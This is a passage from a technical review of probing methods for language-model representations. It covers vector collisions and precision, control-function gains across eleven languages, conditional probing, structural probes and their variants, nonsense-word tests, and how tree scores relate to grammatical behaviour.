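The margin shows when rounding is safe. Rounding changes each number by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$, which is less than half the margin if

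$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

For Llama, $\sqrt d$ is 64, so rounding to 8 bits is safe if $R$ is less than about twice the margin, and rounding to 4 bits is safe if $R$ is less than about an eighth of the margin. Von Strauss reports that the layers meet the first condition, but that the deeper ones, where the collisions appear, fail the second. This check is approximate because the margins come from the closest 1 per cent of prompts, not from the single closest pair.

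Longer prompts may also be harder to distinguish. As von Strauss lengthened prompts from 16 to 512 tokens, the vectors of the hardest pairs tended to differ less per differing token. There were no collisions at ordinary precision, but the trend suggests that very long prompts need more precision.

### How many prompts can one vector distinguish?

At some length, collisions become unavoidable. If Llama stores each of its 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, a vector holds

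$$4{,}096\times16=65{,}536\text{ bits},$$

so there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one of them takes $\log_2 128{,}256$, or about 16.97, bits. Dividing gives

$$\frac{65{,}536}{16.97}\approx3{,}862\text{ tokens.}$$

There are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible vectors, so at least two such prompts must share a final vector. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Collisions could also start with shorter prompts. If the vectors were spread at random over the possible values, we would expect the first collisions at about 1,930 tokens, since the number of pairs of prompts grows with the square of the number of prompts.

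This counting argument doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited digits. The count also includes every possible token sequence, and nearly all of these are gibberish. If ordinary text carried 3 bits per token, for example, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 21,800 tokens.

The limit doesn't affect BERT. Its input has at most 512 word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, which takes about 7,600 bits to specify. One vector of 768 numbers holds 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision and 12,288 at 16-bit precision. The limit also doesn't affect the complete set of vectors in any of these models, because each additional token adds another vector.

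### Why some collisions are harmless

A collision reduces the information about a label only if the inputs that share a vector differ in how likely each label is. Let $S$ be the input, including the position of the word to be tagged, and $R$ the vector. The loss is

$$I(T;S)-I(T;R)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid r(s))\big)\Big],$$

where $p(\cdot\mid r(s))$ averages the label probabilities of all inputs that share the vector $r(s)$, weighted by how common they are. The loss is zero if all of those inputs have the same label probabilities, however many there are.

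Suppose two prompts of 4,000 tokens differ only in a person's name in the first sentence. If both produce the same final vector, a probe that tags the last word loses nothing, because the name doesn't affect the tag, but a probe for the name couldn't tell which one appeared. Tagging would suffer if "love" had the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", since it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. If the two sentences were equally common, that vector would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag, while the sentences themselves leave none.

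Rare collisions lose little information, even when the colliding inputs have different labels. With 17 part-of-speech tags, inputs that share a vector lose at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4.09$ bits each on average. If collisions affected one word token in a million, the average loss over all tokens would be at most about 0.000004 bits per token, far too little for a probing experiment to detect. The equal-information theorem therefore holds almost exactly for syntax as long as sentences with different grammatical analyses rarely share a vector, even if the model isn't injective.

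## How much do contextual representations add to word identity?

Assigning each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag, regardless of context, gets about 90 per cent of the Penn Treebank's tags right. A probe that reaches 95 per cent on BERT's vectors may therefore owe most of its score to word identity. To measure what context adds, researchers have to subtract the score a probe could get from the word alone.

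### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues do this with a control function, a function $c$ that takes a contextual vector and discards part of its information. Their control functions have two steps. The first recovers the word type from the vector, which is possible in principle if no two tokens share a vector. The second looks up that type in a table of fixed vectors. Every "love" then gets the same vector, whatever the sentence. (In practice, the researchers know the word already and go straight to the table.)

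The gain is the information lost in this step:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R) \ge 0.$$

It can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. And since $R$ determines $c(R)$, knowing both is the same as knowing $R$, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(T;R) = I(T;c(R)) + I(T;R\mid c(R)).$$

The gain is therefore the conditional mutual information $I(T;R\mid c(R))$, or how much the contextual vector adds for someone who already has the control. If every contextual vector is unique and the table gives each word type its own vector, the gain equals $I(T;S\mid W)$, the fact about the language that perfect probes would measure:

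$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;S\mid W) = H(T\mid W) - H(T\mid S).$$

In the three sentences with "love", the tag has 0.92 bits of entropy given the word alone and none given the sentence, so the gain is 0.92 bits. For "the", which is almost always a determiner, the gain is close to zero. If one token in ten behaved like "love" and the rest like "the", the average gain would be about 0.09 bits. A small average gain on tagging may therefore mean that few words are ambiguous, even if the model handles the ambiguous ones well.

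### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their main control was fastText, with separate vectors for each language. The table gives cross-entropies in bits, so lower numbers are better. The estimated gain is fastText's figure minus BERT's, calculated before rounding.

| Language | Tags: fastText | Tags: BERT | Gain | Labels: fastText | Labels: BERT | Gain |
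|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Marathi | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Czech | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
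| Basque | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Finnish | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT did better than fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, though by very little in Tamil and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech is not very ambiguous, so tagging is a poor task for studying what context contributes.

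A simple count supports them. They tallied how often each word type takes each tag in the treebank, which gives a direct estimate of $H(T\mid W)$ of 0.26 bits for English and 0.08 for Turkish. Such estimates are too low, because a word that occurs only once or twice looks less ambiguous than it is, while the fastText probe's cross-entropy is too high. The true English value therefore probably lies between 0.26 and 0.39 bits. Since BERT's vectors leave at most about 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag, the true gain on English tags is between 0.03 and 0.39 bits, a wide range around the published estimate of 0.16.

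### Why an estimated gain can be negative

Each of the two cross-entropies includes the error of its own probe. If $\mathrm{KL}_R$ is the error of the probe on BERT and $\mathrm{KL}_c$ the error of the probe on the control, the estimated gain is

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_c - \mathrm{KL}_R.$$

The estimate falls below zero when the BERT probe's error exceeds the other probe's by more than the true gain. For Turkish tags, the estimate is −0.13 bits, so the error on BERT must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the error on fastText. BERT's vectors may well identify the word, but a probe has to learn to recognise it from about 38,000 labelled examples. Because fastText builds its vectors from word pieces, those for different forms of a Turkish word already resemble each other. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data and say they have not yet found a remedy.

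Small corpora can't be the whole explanation, because the Finnish probes had about 163,000 training tokens, not far below the 204,000 for English, and the gain was still negative. Multilingual BERT may also be at a disadvantage because it uses one set of weights for every language.

Probe error can also inflate a gain. Another control starts from one-hot vectors and learns a vector for each word type during training. It identifies the word just as fastText does, so the true gain over each control should be the same. In Turkish, however, the estimated gain is 0.52 bits over one-hot vectors and −0.13 bits over fastText. Context can't account for this 0.65-bit difference. The one-hot probe has no trained vector for a word absent from its training text, while fastText can still use the word's parts.

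The largest tagging gain, 0.27 bits for Korean, may have a similar cause. FastText leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the Korean tags, while an estimate from counting the tags of each word type gives only 0.14. That estimate is too low, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fastText is a weak baseline for Korean and that some of BERT's gain comes from making the word itself easier to recognise.

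### What "at most 12%" measures

Pimentel and colleagues report that BERT encodes "at most 12% more information than a simple baseline". The figure comes from English dependency labels, and "at most" means that English had the highest estimate of the eleven languages, not that 12% is an upper bound on the gain.

The 12 per cent is the gain divided by the total entropy of the labels, 0.55 out of 4.48 bits. The words themselves remove most of that entropy. FastText accounts for 3.48 bits and BERT for 4.03, which is 16 per cent more. A better measure of what context adds is the share of the remaining uncertainty that it removes. FastText leaves 1.00 bit and BERT leaves 0.45, so more than half of the uncertainty disappears. Accuracy rises from 78 to 91 per cent, so errors also fall by more than half. In Korean, BERT removes 47 per cent of the uncertainty that fastText leaves, but in Turkish it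 removes only about 4 per cent.

The dependency probes also received each word's correct head, so even the fastText baseline had information from the sentence about which two words belong together. BERT could add only the kind of relation, such as whether "love" is the subject or the object of "blind". When *Pareto Probing* made its probes find the heads themselves, BERT's lead over fastText in English was much larger than on tagging.

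### Conditional probing

The gain is a conditional quantity in theory, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel's team estimated it by training one probe on BERT and another on the baseline, then subtracting one result from the other. Hewitt's team calls this method baselined probing. Under it, a representation scores lower if it lacks any information that a probe can easily extract from the baseline.

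Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates the problem with a sentence that contains "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on word vectors without context gives both uses the same tag and gets 75 per cent of the words right. A second representation encodes a word's tag only when it differs from the word's most common tag, and is otherwise zero. A probe on this representation alone scores 25 per cent, so baselined probing, which subtracts the baseline's score, gives −50 points. But the representation supplies the information the baseline lacks, so a probe that receives both the vectors and this representation gets every word right, 25 points more than the baseline.

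Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline to both probes. The first receives the baseline vector $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, and the second receives $B$ joined to the contextual vector $R$. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the information about the tag that probes of the chosen family can use in $R$ beyond what they can use in $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

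As with ordinary V-information, the true value is never negative, because the second probe can ignore $R$. This deals with the main cause of the negative gains, though estimates can still be slightly negative. On a sentiment task, for example, adding layer 0 to RoBERTa's layer 4 raised the cross-entropy from 0.545 to 0.549 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text, with layer 0 as the baseline. One aim was to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for predicting tags because word identity is easier to read there. With baselined probing, the first layer provides 0.20 bits beyond layer 0 and the second provides 0.16. With conditional probing, they provide 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead thus falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02, which suggests that word identity explains about half of it.

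For RoBERTa, the table shows how many bits of uncertainty remain when the probe uses one layer alone and when it also uses layer 0.

| RoBERTa layer | Tags, alone | Tags, with layer 0 | Labels, alone | Labels, with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.335 | 1.468 | 1.466 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 |

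When the probe reads each layer alone, uncertainty about tags rises by 0.044 bits from layer 4 to the last layer. When the probe also has layer 0, the rise is only 0.007 bits. Most of the rise therefore comes from the word's identity becoming harder to read in the upper layers, while the contribution of context stays almost the same. Adding layer 0 removes only about a quarter of the rise for dependency labels, and it doesn't change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

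Context also adds a lot in these results. Layer 4 removes about two-thirds of the uncertainty that layer 0 leaves about tags, and 60 per cent of what it leaves about dependency labels. For the labels, this reduction is 0.87 bits, compared with 0.55 in Pimentel's English experiment. The two figures come from different models, corpora and probes, but one likely reason for the difference is that Hewitt's probe receives only the word's own vector and is not given the head.

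Some of these bits may not come from context, however. The baseline is what a linear probe can read from layer 0, which may be less than the word type reveals. A layer that transformed each word's vector separately, without attention, could make the word's usual tag easier to read, and conditional probing would count the improvement as new information.

A linear probe can also miss part of the contribution of context. It computes one set of scores from the baseline and another from the contextual vector, then adds them. Suppose the contextual vector encoded only whether a word has its less common tag. The probe would need to use this information to shift the scores toward "verb" for a word that is usually a noun, and toward "noun" for a word that is usually a verb. It can't do both, because the contextual vector adds the same amount to each tag's score whatever the word is.

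### The same word as noun and verb

Another way to control for word identity is to hold the word fixed. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 78 English word forms, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a set of treebanks. They also collected 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. A dictionary that assigns each word a single label can't do better than chance at telling a word's two uses apart when both are equally common.

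They averaged each word's vectors separately for its two uses, and split each average into parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what "walk" keeps in both uses, $\beta(c)$ is what verbs share, and the interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is what is particular to "walk" as a verb. At layer 0, where a word form has nearly the same vector in both uses, the interaction makes up less than 1 per cent of the combined size of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. By the deepest layer, this rises to between 5 and 24 per cent, depending on the model and the category.

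The researchers then tested whether the interaction reveals the word's class. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to distinguish its noun and verb uses. They used the deepest layer of two models, a version of Pythia and OPT-BabyLM, which was trained on roughly the amount of language available to a child.

| Model | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
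|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 80% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 84% |

When the labels were shuffled within each word, accuracy fell to between 50 and 52 per cent. The probes had therefore found information in the contextual vectors that word identity alone could not provide. Some of this information was specific to each word, since the general noun–verb direction had been removed. A probe that applies one linear rule to every word would miss the word-specific information.

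It is less certain that the probes detected grammatical class. Both models process text from left to right, so the vector for "walk" may contain information about a preceding "the" or "to", which would usually be enough to distinguish the noun from the verb. Houghton and colleagues report that only a small part of the interaction comes from the words' particular contexts. But their probes use the vectors of individual tokens, which also contain that contextual part. It would be useful to compare each model with an untrained copy, because Zhang and Bowman found that untrained networks preserve the identities of neighbouring words very well.

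### Predicting the vectors from words and syntax

A probe can predict a property accurately even if the property accounts for little of the variation between vectors. In Houghton's models, the general difference between the two classes accounts for 1 to 3 per cent of the variation between tokens. Word identity accounts for 19 to 38 per cent, the interaction between word and class accounts for 2 to 8 per cent, and the rest depends on the individual context.

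Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure such contributions by running the probe backwards. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from a description of the word and its place in the sentence. FastText vectors of 100 numbers represent the word. The syntactic features include its part of speech, its dependency label and its depth in the syntax tree. The researchers fit the regression with all the features, remove one group, fit it again and see how much more of the variation it fails to explain:

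$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2.$$

Removing either the syntactic features or the fastText word embeddings increased the unexplained variation in BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, a speech model, and removing fastText increased it more. If syntax were only a by-product of word identity, removing the syntactic features while keeping fastText should have made no difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that words and syntax contribute independently, with words contributing more.

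This evidence is weaker than it seems because fastText is an imperfect stand-in for word identity. A linear classifier on these 100-number vectors gets only 62.8 per cent of the part-of-speech tags right, far fewer than a dictionary would. The regression can therefore use the part-of-speech feature to recover facts about the word type that it can't get from fastText. The syntactic group also includes word position and sentence length, and BERT's vectors could reflect either without encoding any grammar. A stricter test would give every word type its own feature and remove position and length separately.

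The ranking of words above syntax is also uncertain, because a larger group of features can explain more. When the researchers compressed the fastText vectors to 25 numbers each for one of the speech models, the vectors' contribution fell to 57 per cent of the original.

### When the probe supplies the context

In the tagging experiments, the probe's input is a single word's vector, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from the model. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tests a probe that has access to the whole sentence. The task is to predict from text how strongly a speaker emphasises each word, on a three-level scale. The labels come from the pitch, loudness and timing of recorded audiobooks. One of the models probed is Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with about 28 billion parameters.

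| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Bidirectional LSTM probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector for each word type | not reported | 66.6% |
| Qwen's layer 0 | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen's best layer | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Giving each word its most frequent label scores 62.0 per cent. The LSTM probe scores only 1.2 points higher on Qwen's vectors than on random ones. But the LSTM reads the vectors of all the words in order, and with about two million labelled words to train on, it can learn how context affects emphasis even from random vectors. The small difference therefore doesn't show that Qwen's layers add little to word identity. The linear probe receives only one word's vector at a time, and it scores 3.8 points higher on Qwen's best layer than on layer 0. For this reason, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis rely on linear probes for their claims about what the model represents.

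Pimentel's advice to use the best available probe needs a qualification when the probe reads the whole sentence. A deeper probe on a single vector can only make better use of the information in that vector, but a probe that reads the whole sentence can do computation that the model would otherwise have done. Its score then moves towards a measure of how far the text determines the label. This fits the results on emphasis, where the best score from any text model, including models fine-tuned on the task, was 68.8 per cent, only 2.2 points above the LSTM on random vectors. Two people reading the same passage aloud agree on only 63.8 per cent of the labels, so the text leaves much of the emphasis undetermined.

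Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared occurrences of the same word, using 948 words that speakers emphasise in some sentences but not in others. They measured how often a probe ranked an emphasised occurrence of a word above an unemphasised one, where guessing would give 0.50. The linear probe scored 0.52 on Qwen's layer 0 and 0.69 on its best layer. A classifier given only the word's position in the sentence scored 0.54, so position accounts for little of the improvement.

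## What probing results support about syntax in transformers

The best-known claim from probing is that transformers encode parse trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on one another. This claim can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The vectors contain syntax | A proof or a search for collisions, showing that different sentences get different vectors |
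| The model makes syntax linearly available | A linear probe that recovers trees better from the trained model than from word vectors or an untrained model |
| The vectors hold syntax beyond lexical cues | The same advantage on sentences where word meanings don't hint at the structure |
| The model uses syntax | An intervention that changes only the syntactic information and alters the output as grammar predicts |

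We hardly need a probe to support the claim that the vectors contain syntax, because it is almost certainly true of any transformer, even one with random weights. The other claims depend on experiments, many of which use the same probe or a variant of it.

### The structural probe

In a syntax tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart, while "store" and "was" are four links apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence. The distances are enough to rebuild the tree, by joining every pair of words at distance 1.

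Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, look for these distances in a model's vectors. Their probe consists of one matrix $B$, which maps each vector into a new space. The squared distance between two words in that space is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring the squared distances as close as possible to the number of links between words in hand-made trees. For a new sentence, the researchers compute the distance between each pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length.

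Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but squared distances can also fit trees that unsquared distances can't. In "greed can blind love", the other three words all depend on "blind". If $B$ puts "blind" at the origin and each of the others one unit along its own axis, every dependent has a squared distance of 1 from "blind" and 2 from each other dependent, as in the tree. With unsquared distances, two words that are each 1 from "blind" and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three words can't all be opposite one another.

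The table gives results on the Penn Treebank. The first column of numbers is the share of correct links that the probe finds, ignoring their direction and label. The second is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Vectors | Links found | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of nearby layer-0 vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 |
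| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

These results are good evidence that trained models make syntax linearly available. The probe's only input for a pair of words is the difference between their vectors, so it can't compute how the rest of the sentence affects the pair. Training also matters, since ELMo's first layer scores 17 points higher than an untrained LSTM of the same size. The table has no untrained transformer, but the architectural bottleneck experiment included one, and training made a clear difference there too.

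The probe also needs few dimensions to recover the trees. The larger BERT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but letting $B$ map them to more than 64 or 128 did not improve accuracy further.

The scores don't show that BERT added information the sentence lacked, or that BERT uses the trees. The blog post acknowledges that probing addresses only a "proxy question", whether that particular probe can extract the property. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural probe to parse more accurately than theirs, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that a single distance, defined for the whole space, relates every word to every other.

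### Training the same matrix as a parser

Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix $B$ and changed only how they trained it. They used the loss of a standard parser, the structured perceptron:

$$\ell=\sum_{(i,j)\in t}d_B(h_i,h_j)-\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'}d_B(h_i,h_j).$$

Here $t$ is the correct tree and $t'$ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence. The loss is zero when no tree is shorter than the correct one. In "greed can blind love", the loss is the same whether "greed" and "love" are 1.5 or 50 units apart, as long as each is close to "blind". The structural probe's loss also depends on that distance. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs but only 19 links, so most of the structural probe's training concerns pairs that the tree doesn't link.

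On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser found more of the correct links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine, mostly because the parser is not trained to fit the distances between distant pairs of words. When Maudslay and colleagues built a tree from each method's distances and measured distance by counting the links between words in that tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

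The structural probe and the parser choose from the same set of matrices, so the probe's score is not the most that such a matrix can recover. This strengthens the case that syntax is linearly available in BERT, but not the stricter hypothesis about a distance between all words, which the parser doesn't test. Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer counting links because researchers understand that measure better, and they ask anyone proposing a new measure to justify it.

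### The non-linear version

Other researchers questioned the restriction to linear maps. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with one based on a radial-basis function (RBF), without adding any parameters:

$$d_{\text{RBF}}(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

On multilingual BERT, the RBF probe found a larger share of links than the original probe in all six languages tested. The share rose from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent in English, from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil, and by about 3 points in each of the other four. Two other non-linear versions didn't consistently improve on the original. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. They also point out that the RBF resembles the formula for attention. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity,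 and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one on BERT.

However, the improvement does not support White and colleagues' conclusion. For any given $B$, their RBF distance always rises when the linear distance rises, so the two distances rank word pairs in the same order. Minimum spanning trees and rank correlations depend only on that order, so a linear probe that used the RBF probe's matrix would produce the same trees and the same scores.

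The gain must come from training, which produces a better matrix when the loss uses the RBF. As White and colleagues suggest, this is probably because the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, much as the parser's loss does. In English the distance correlation fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.721, which is consistent with the probe neglecting distant pairs. The experiment confirms that the training objective matters, but it does not show whether BERT stores trees linearly.

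### Which links the probes recover

Average accuracy over all links can hide large differences, because many links join neighbouring words and are easy to guess. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral with 80,000 artificial sentences. In some, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb. A distance of three words reduced the probe's accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten links it was no better than that of trees built from the raw vectors without a trained matrix.

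Intervening nouns caused errors too. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to attach the verb to "cat", the noun next to it. An extended probe that also learns the direction and label of each link lost accuracy more slowly with distance.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the probe's score separately for each grammatical relation in five transformers. In BERT, the probe did very well on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten", and better on objects than on subjects. It did worst on adverbial clauses, such as "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where it has to link "burned" to "forgot". Frequency doesn't explain the gap between passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses, because the two are about equally common in the corpus.

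Two factors accounted for most of the variation in the probe's performance between relations. One is how far apart the words usually are and how much that distance varies. The other is how much the head words' vectors differ from one another; the probe does worse when they differ more.

A probe that recovered an abstract notion of "subject" or "clause" should depend less on either factor. But long links are also harder for parsers, so the effect of distance doesn't mean that the probe detects only proximity. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes were far more accurate overall than a baseline that links neighbouring words. When Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, none of the pattern appeared, so information about which words tend to occur together is not enough to produce it.

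### Sentences with nonsense words

Word meanings often reveal a sentence's structure, so a probe could link "chef" to "cooked" because chefs cook, without any grammatical analysis. To remove such cues, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form, wherever one was available. The invented words had ordinary English endings, function words such as "the" stayed, and each sentence kept its original tree.

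Two probes, the structural probe and a parser version of it, were trained on normal English and tested on nonsense sentences. Across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the parser version found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer syntactic links in the nonsense sentences than in normal ones. All three models still outperformed the baselines, and BERT led fastText vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points.

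Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by distance correlation, and it did less well. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts a typical tree for the sentence's length.

| Model | Lead on normal sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

GPT-2 scored below even the baseline that links each word to the next, with a correlation of 0.580 against 0.584. Baselines that ignore the words do well partly because there are few possible trees. Five words can form only 125 trees when links have no direction or label, compared with just over a billion when they have both.

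Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning and that nobody should cite such results as evidence about syntax. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the problem may lie in the probes. A probe trained on vectors for real words may not work on vectors for words the model has never seen. Training the probe on nonsense sentences would have been fairer, but they didn't have enough invented words.

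Some of the drop is also unavoidable. In "she ate the salad with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" modifies "ate", while in "she ate the salad with tomatoes", "with tomatoes" modifies "salad". Once nonsense words replace "ate", "salad" and "fork", no reader can tell which tree is correct, so even a perfect probe on a perfect model would lose accuracy. Scores from human readers would show how much of the 15.4-point drop this ambiguity explains.

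BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points is therefore fairly good evidence for syntax beyond lexical cues. The fastText baseline also has the function words, word endings and positions, but only for one word at a time, so BERT's advantage must come from combining them across the sentence. But this is one experiment on English models from before 2020, and later work has often not addressed the problem. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which studies how BERT builds trees layer by layer, lists the influence of meaning among its limitations.

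### An Italian construction

Another way to separate grammar from word meaning is to study a pattern whose meaning doesn't follow from its words. *'Layer su Layer'* (Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini, 2026) examines Italian phrases that repeat a noun around a preposition, such as "porta a porta" (door to door) and "gomito a gomito" (elbow to elbow). Depending on the phrase, the pattern expresses succession, contact or accumulation. Using the preposition's vector in four models of the BERT family, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish the construction from lookalikes such as "da agenzia ad agenzia" (from agency to agency) and, in a separate task, to identify its meaning.

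The probes accurately distinguished the construction from its lookalikes. But a probe on fastText vectors also scored well above chance, and BERT's vectors beat it only from the middle layers onwards. The probe more often misclassified lookalikes as the construction when their kind was missing from the training data. For the meaning task, fastText vectors of the inflected noun were an even stronger baseline, because a plural noun indicates the accumulation reading. BERT's vectors beat them only in the highest layers.

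The best evidence of abstraction comes from prepositions that were absent from the probe's training data. On 100 phrases with "per" (by) and "dopo" (after), accuracy approached 90 per cent in the last layers, while the fastText baselines dropped sharply. However, all 100 phrases expressed succession, so a probe that tended to label unfamiliar input as succession would also have scored well. A test set covering several meanings would rule this out. Gorzoni and colleagues add that their probes can't show whether the models rely on this information.

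### Do better trees mean better grammar?

If models use the trees that probes find, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. It measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

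The tree scores barely predicted the BLiMP scores. A model that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the difference was not statistically significant. Scores from a probe that predicts each word's head showed no relation to BLiMP scores. Of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover word similarity rather than syntax predicted results on irregular word forms just as convincingly.

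The comparison between models is a weak test because their average BLiMP scores span only about eight points, and 32 models are too few to detect a modest relation in so narrow a range. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared sentences within each model. For four difficult kinds of sentence pair, they checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four, finding the link and choosing the right sentence coincided in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models.

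Unrelated outcomes would give about the same figure. If a probe finds the link in 60 per cent of sentences and the model independently chooses correctly in 70 per cent, the two agree in

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=54\%$$

of cases. Across all 67 kinds of pair, there were only eight in which at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right.

A tree score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues' result leaves open whether models use the trees, although they argue that it preempts the question. All 32 models could use trees and still differ on BLiMP for other reasons. They may also use syntactic information in a form that these probes don't measure.

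Interventions are a more direct test, but their results are also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker and colleagues altered the syntactic information a probe had found and saw predictable changes in behaviour, though not reliably across models and probes. In amnesic probing, the effect of removing dependency labels from BERT depended heavily on the method.

### A direction for grammaticality

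A model might also represent whether a sentence is grammatical without representing a tree that a probe can find. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is even simpler than a trained linear classifier. It subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones,

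$$\theta=\mu_{\text{gram}}-\mu_{\text{ungram}},$$

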